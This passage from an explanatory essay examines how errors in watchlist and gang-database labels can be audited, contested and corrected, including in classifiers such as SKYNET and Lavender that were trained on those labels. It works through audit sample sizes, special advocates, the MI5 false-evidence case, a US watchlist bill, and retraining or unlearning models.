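2. A source record for every label, showing who assigned it, when and on what evidence. US officials once made watchlist entries from FBI reports that the bureau never meant as nominations. The record should lead back to what somebody saw or heard, because a record that leads only to another agency's label leaves that label to be traced as well.
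3. Random audits by outsiders. CalGang's users audited themselves and overlooked 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them infants when police listed them. The outsiders should draw the sample, since an agency that picks the files can pick tidy ones.
4. Separate error estimates for flagged and unflagged people. The 90% reported for Lavender came from people it had marked, so it gave no information about militants it had missed.
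5. Notice, with reasons specific enough to answer. Saad bin Khalid learned that officials suspected an "association" with a terrorist organisation, but apparently not what the association was.
6. A decision-maker who judges the evidence afresh and can order a correction. In Khalid's case TSA relied on the screening centre's analysis, and the judges deferred to TSA.
7. Correction everywhere the label was copied, including any model trained on it. The screening centre's correction of Rahinah Ibrahim's entry did not automatically reach the copies it had already sent out.

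Research on contestable AI applies mostly to notice and review. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules that developers must follow in advance. They distinguish precise rules from open-ended standards, and rights to a procedure from rights to a particular result. The No Fly redress process mostly gives people a procedure. The EU ruling for Yassin Kadi went further by entitling him to win unless the authority could substantiate at least one of its reasons.

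*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers build in ways for people to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. These would help with a bad label only if the review covers the training data. Someone who gets a classifier's decision overturned, but not the label behind it, may be flagged again the next time the agency runs the program.

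### How many files an auditor has to read

Suppose 5% of the labels on a list are wrong. A randomly chosen record then has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that 59 in a row are right is

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%

If the true error rate were 5% or more, an auditor who checked 59 records would find them all clean less than one time in 20. Statisticians would say she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To be as confident that it is below 1%, she needs 299 clean records, because an error rate of 1% would produce that result only 4.95% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹).

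A rule that allows no errors is harsh on good lists. If only 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong label. An auditor can allow for a few errors by reading more records:

| Most errors allowed in the sample | Records needed to show a rate below 5% | Records needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

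She has to choose the row before she starts. If she plans to read 59 but carries on to 93 whenever she finds one error, a list with 5% errors will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The length of the list hardly affects these numbers, so 299 records are enough for a list of 1.1 million people. But a sample that size from the US watchlist would contain only one or two of its roughly 6,000 Americans. An overseer who wants a figure for Americans, or for a particular sub-list or nominating agency, needs a separate sample for each.

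The auditor would have to examine far more unflagged people than flagged ones. To show that fewer than three in 100,000 unflagged people are threats, she would have to examine about 100,000 of them and find no threats. If she instead searches an agency's investigation files for omissions, she should report that she cannot estimate the overall rate.

### Errors that do not show in the file

The arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every error she draws. If the files reveal only some errors, a clean sample limits only the visible ones:

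share of errors visible in the file × true error rate < 5%

If half of the errors can be detected from the files, 59 clean records show only that the true error rate is below about 10%. If a tenth can be detected, the limit is about 50%. If none can, the sample gives no limit, however many files are read.

A British case shows how this can defeat even reviewers with security clearance. In January 2022, when the government sought an injunction against the BBC over a story about a man called X, a senior MI5 officer testified that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied to a BBC journalist that X was its informant. When lawyers with security clearance asked about this, MI5 affirmed the evidence and added detail. The High Court's *Attorney General v BBC and Beth v Investigatory Powers Tribunal press summary* (2025) records that the evidence was false. The BBC proved this in February 2025 with the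 journalist's notes and recordings of phone calls.

By then MI5 had misled two branches of the High Court, a specialist tribunal, the commissioner who oversees surveillance and the security-cleared lawyers, according to the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*. More reviewers would not have helped if they had relied on the same officer. *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (Centre for Women's Justice, 2025) reports that the tribunal's president later called for unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies are telling the truth.

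An auditor of labels could do something similar with part of her sample. For, say, 59 of the 299 records, she would question the official who made the entry, contact the original source, look for travel or court records and, where it is safe, interview the person. If she finds ten errors this way, and reading the files alone had revealed only four of them, then reading the files catches roughly 40% of errors, and she should multiply the error rate she found in the other files by about 2.5. This correction is rough with only ten errors, but without it she would have to assume that reading the files catches every error.

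### Lawyers who can read the secret evidence

The cleared lawyers in the MI5 case were special advocates, whom the UK has used since 1997 when a court considers evidence that one side may not see. Chamberlain (2026) explains the arrangement in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*. The government's law officers appoint a security-cleared lawyer, almost always the one the excluded person has chosen. The advocate reads the secret material, argues for disclosing more of it, and challenges the rest before the judge. She represents the excluded person's interests but is not his lawyer and takes no instructions from him.

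A special advocate for Khalid could have tested whether the allegations came from his estranged mother and whether anything else supported them. But special advocates generally need the court's permission to discuss the case with the person concerned once they have read the secret evidence, so she could not freely have asked Khalid where he was on a particular day. American courts have let the lawyers of Guantánamo Bay detainees get clearance to read classified evidence, though they may not pass it on to their clients. Under either method, someone other than the judges could have challenged the government's account in Khalid's case, which the judges had to test themselves.

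Such lawyers also have to be independent. In some early British cases, detainees refused to take part because the law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers detaining them. Britain's responses included letting people choose their advocates and creating a separate support office in 2006. But the office's staff are still employees of the Government Legal Department, which defends the government in these cases.

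In January 2026, staff from the Government Legal Department entered a special advocate's office and took sensitive material from her safe, including legally privileged documents, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department removal of sensitive material from Special Advocate* (2026). The files came from an earlier case about CIA prisons, and she had used them to win an argument over how much the government must disclose in a similar case. Chamberlain found that government lawyers at the hearings could see she was using the files and did not object. But he held that an advocate may use secret documents only in the case for which she received them, unless an exception applies.

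That limit protects secrets, but it can stop an advocate from using what she knows about an informant who appears in two cases. An auditor with access to the whole database could compare the two cases, which is a reason to require audits as well as individual hearings.

The system also needs money. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reported that 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments in April 2024 because of poor support. Their pay rates had not changed since 2001. In May 2024, the UK government responded to an independent review of the system and defended closed hearings as a proper balance between open justice and national security. Recruitment has continued, and Three Raymond Buildings' *Attorney General's Panel of Special Advocates* (2025) announced one new appointment.

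The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts 13 applications to use secret evidence under the main statute in the year to June 2025. The count excludes older schemes, such as the one for immigration appeals, but such a small caseload suggests that the government could afford to support the advocates properly.

### An agency that audits itself

In August 2025, U.S. Representative Bennie Thompson introduced House bill 4971, the *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025). It would require the Department of Homeland Security to check every new watchlist nomination it makes, review its nominations of Americans and permanent residents each year, and run random audits every month. If an audit found that an entry contained an error or no longer met the criteria, the department would have 24 hours to notify the screening centre and the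 counterterrorism centre. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *HR4971 Terror Watchlist Bill Fact Sheet* argues that government guidance only recommends such reviews, and that listing criminal gangs as terrorists has made mistakes more likely.

The bill would catch outdated and badly supported entries sooner, but its audits fall short. The department's own intelligence office would run them, and they would cover only the department's nominations, not those of the FBI or the intelligence agencies. The bill sets no sample size. It requires an annual report to Congress on how many identities the department referred for correction, but not on how many it reviewed. Without the second number, Congress could not tell whether 200 corrections came from 300 reviews or 30,000. The bill also would not require anyone to tell the listed person or correct copies outside the central databases.

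The bill has made little progress. WTFVote's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025) lists its latest action as a referral to a subcommittee on 18 August 2025, and PolicyRisk's *HR4971* shows no cosponsors. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

A stronger disclosure rule might not achieve much either. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules requiring developers to describe their training data can fail because the required information doesn't serve the rule's purpose, because nobody checks that it is true, or because nobody acts on it. The paper compares these rules with American food labels. In 1994 regulators tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the two responsible agencies later gave up random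 testing.

For watchlists and gang databases, the first problem would arise if an agency published the size and source of its training set but the overseer needed to see a random sample of the labels. The third could arise even after a good audit. Shen and colleagues also describe how food producers responded to an allergen rule by declaring sesame more often, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. Police who have to justify each gang label might likewise tick more criteria instead of removing weak entries. An overseer therefore needs the power to suspend the classifier until the agency corrects the labels, as well as to demand a report.

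### Correcting a model that has already learned the label

Deleting a label from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training uses the examples to set the model's parameters, and the model then runs on those parameters without using the examples.

SKYNET's first method scored phones by their distance from the average of seven couriers' phones. Suppose six of those phones had each used 40 cell towers and the seventh, wrongly labelled, had used 110, making the average 50. If an analyst deletes the seventh phone from the file, the program will keep comparing every phone with 50 until someone recalculates the average as 40.

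A record can be removed from an average exactly, without retraining. If seven values average 50 and one of them is 110, the other six average (7 × 50 − 110) / 6 = 40. In more complex models, a record has no single contribution to subtract. In a standard random forest, each tree learns from a random selection of the records. One record typically appears in about 63% of the trees, where it can affect how the tree splits the data. In a neural network, each example changes the weights slightly, which affects the changes made by every later example.

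The surest remedy is to correct the training file and retrain the model from scratch, which is possible only if the agency has kept the original data and code. The agency must then choose a new threshold, test the model on corrected labels, score everyone again and review decisions that relied on the old scores. For models the size of SKYNET's, the computing would probably be a small part of the work. A developer can reduce the computing by dividing the data into ten parts, for example, training a separate model on each and averaging their outputs. Correcting one label then requires retraining only one of the ten models.

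*Unlearning* methods remove an example's influence without retraining the whole model. Some are exact, like the subtraction above or the ten separate models. Others only adjust the weights to approximate what retraining would have produced. Shen and colleagues note that deleting information this way does not guarantee that the model's output will change.

Even complete retraining may leave one person's score almost unchanged. If police have listed 200 men as gang members because their brothers are members, and the agency removes one, the model will still learn to flag brothers from the other 199. Anyone who wins a case therefore also needs a note that bars officials from acting on a new flag based on the same evidence. The agency should look for others listed for the same bad reason, since correcting all 200 could change what the model learns.

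The developer also has to decide what replaces the deleted label. If an investigation showed that the man is not a gang member, his record can become a negative example. If it showed only that the evidence was too weak, the developer should leave his record out of the training data.

### Secrecy, cost, evasion and missed threats

Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, who work outside the agencies, can already review classified surveillance data, and the Board has played a major role in exposing violations, Nextgov reported. An audited error rate also need not reveal who is on a list. Agencies can object that outsiders would endanger secrets, and each additional reader does add some risk of a leak, which favours small teams working on the agency's premises. The Board's reduction to a single member also shows that an auditor whom the president can dismiss may be gone when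 an agency needs auditing.

The cost depends mainly on how far auditors go beyond the files. If reading a file takes ten hours and a full investigation takes 100, reading 299 and investigating 59 would take about 8,900 hours, or a year's work for five people. The hours are guesses, but even three times as many would be modest for a list used to screen millions of travellers. Hearings cost more per person, so an overseer might reserve them for people who have lost something substantial, such as the ability to fly.

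The risk of evasion is a stronger objection to notifying people than to audits. Officials can reduce that risk by notifying people only after acting openly against them, and by showing the exact criteria to the auditor and the judge but not the public. Some risk remains, because reasons detailed enough for an innocent person to answer may also help a guilty person work out who informed on them. In those cases, a security-cleared lawyer is an inferior substitute for giving the person full reasons.

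Stricter record requirements could also cause an agency to miss threats. Suppose 130 entries in the invented list of 1,000 names with 70 real threats lack adequate support. If threats are as common among those entries as in the rest of the list, deleting all 130 would remove about nine threats along with 121 harmless people. The agency could instead mark the entries as unsupported, leave them out of training, stop using them to restrict anyone, and give the nominating office a fixed period to find evidence. Investigators would still have the information, so whether this is acceptable depends on what they are allowed to do with a label nobody can check.

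### Leads and decisions

A label serves as a lead when it prompts an official to look for evidence, and as a decision when it changes what a person may do or what happens to them. One sign that a label served as a lead is that the person is treated like anyone else if the official finds nothing.

The best argument for allowing leads is that even a weak label can greatly narrow a search. If 1,000 of SKYNET's 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random phone had a one in 55,000 chance of being a courier's. A flagged phone would have had about a one in ten chance at the lowest error rate the analysts reported. An investigator would be foolish to ignore that difference, and following up the flags could produce the independent evidence the label lacked.

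But leads often turn into decisions. The State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa because the FBI was investigating her, and Israeli officers said that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. Even a real lead can result in surveillance, a search or an arrest for something unrelated, and these burdens fall repeatedly on people who resemble those already listed.

Some officials would go further and base decisions on labels that nobody can check. Their argument is strongest in an emergency, such as when intelligence from a source nobody can question suggests that a man will attack an aircraft tomorrow. Hundreds of people could die if officials wait for proof, while keeping him off the flight would delay him by a day. Even a small chance that the intelligence is right could justify stopping him.

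That reasoning depends on knowing roughly how small the chance is. An agency that has never tested its labels can't say whether one flagged person in ten is dangerous or one in 100,000, so it can't show that the benefit outweighs the harm to everyone else it stops. The argument also weakens with time. A single report may justify delaying someone for a day, but once a person has been on the No Fly List for seven years, the agency has had time to look for more evidence.

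The EU lets authorities freeze assets on suspicion if they can support it with facts, which offers a workable middle position for classifiers. Under a similar rule, an agency could use an uncheckable label or score to choose whom to investigate, but would need specific facts from outside the model, which a judge or cleared lawyer could test, before restricting anyone. In an emergency it could act first, but the restriction would end automatically unless an independent reviewer confirmed those facts within days.

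An overseer could check whether the agency keeps to this by having investigators follow up both flagged people and some randomly chosen unflagged people, without knowing which are which. If the investigators open as many cases against one group as the other, the flags are not helping them. If they open more against flagged people, the overseer still has to read the new evidence, because an investigator might recognise a flagged person from an earlier file and count the old suspicion as a new finding.
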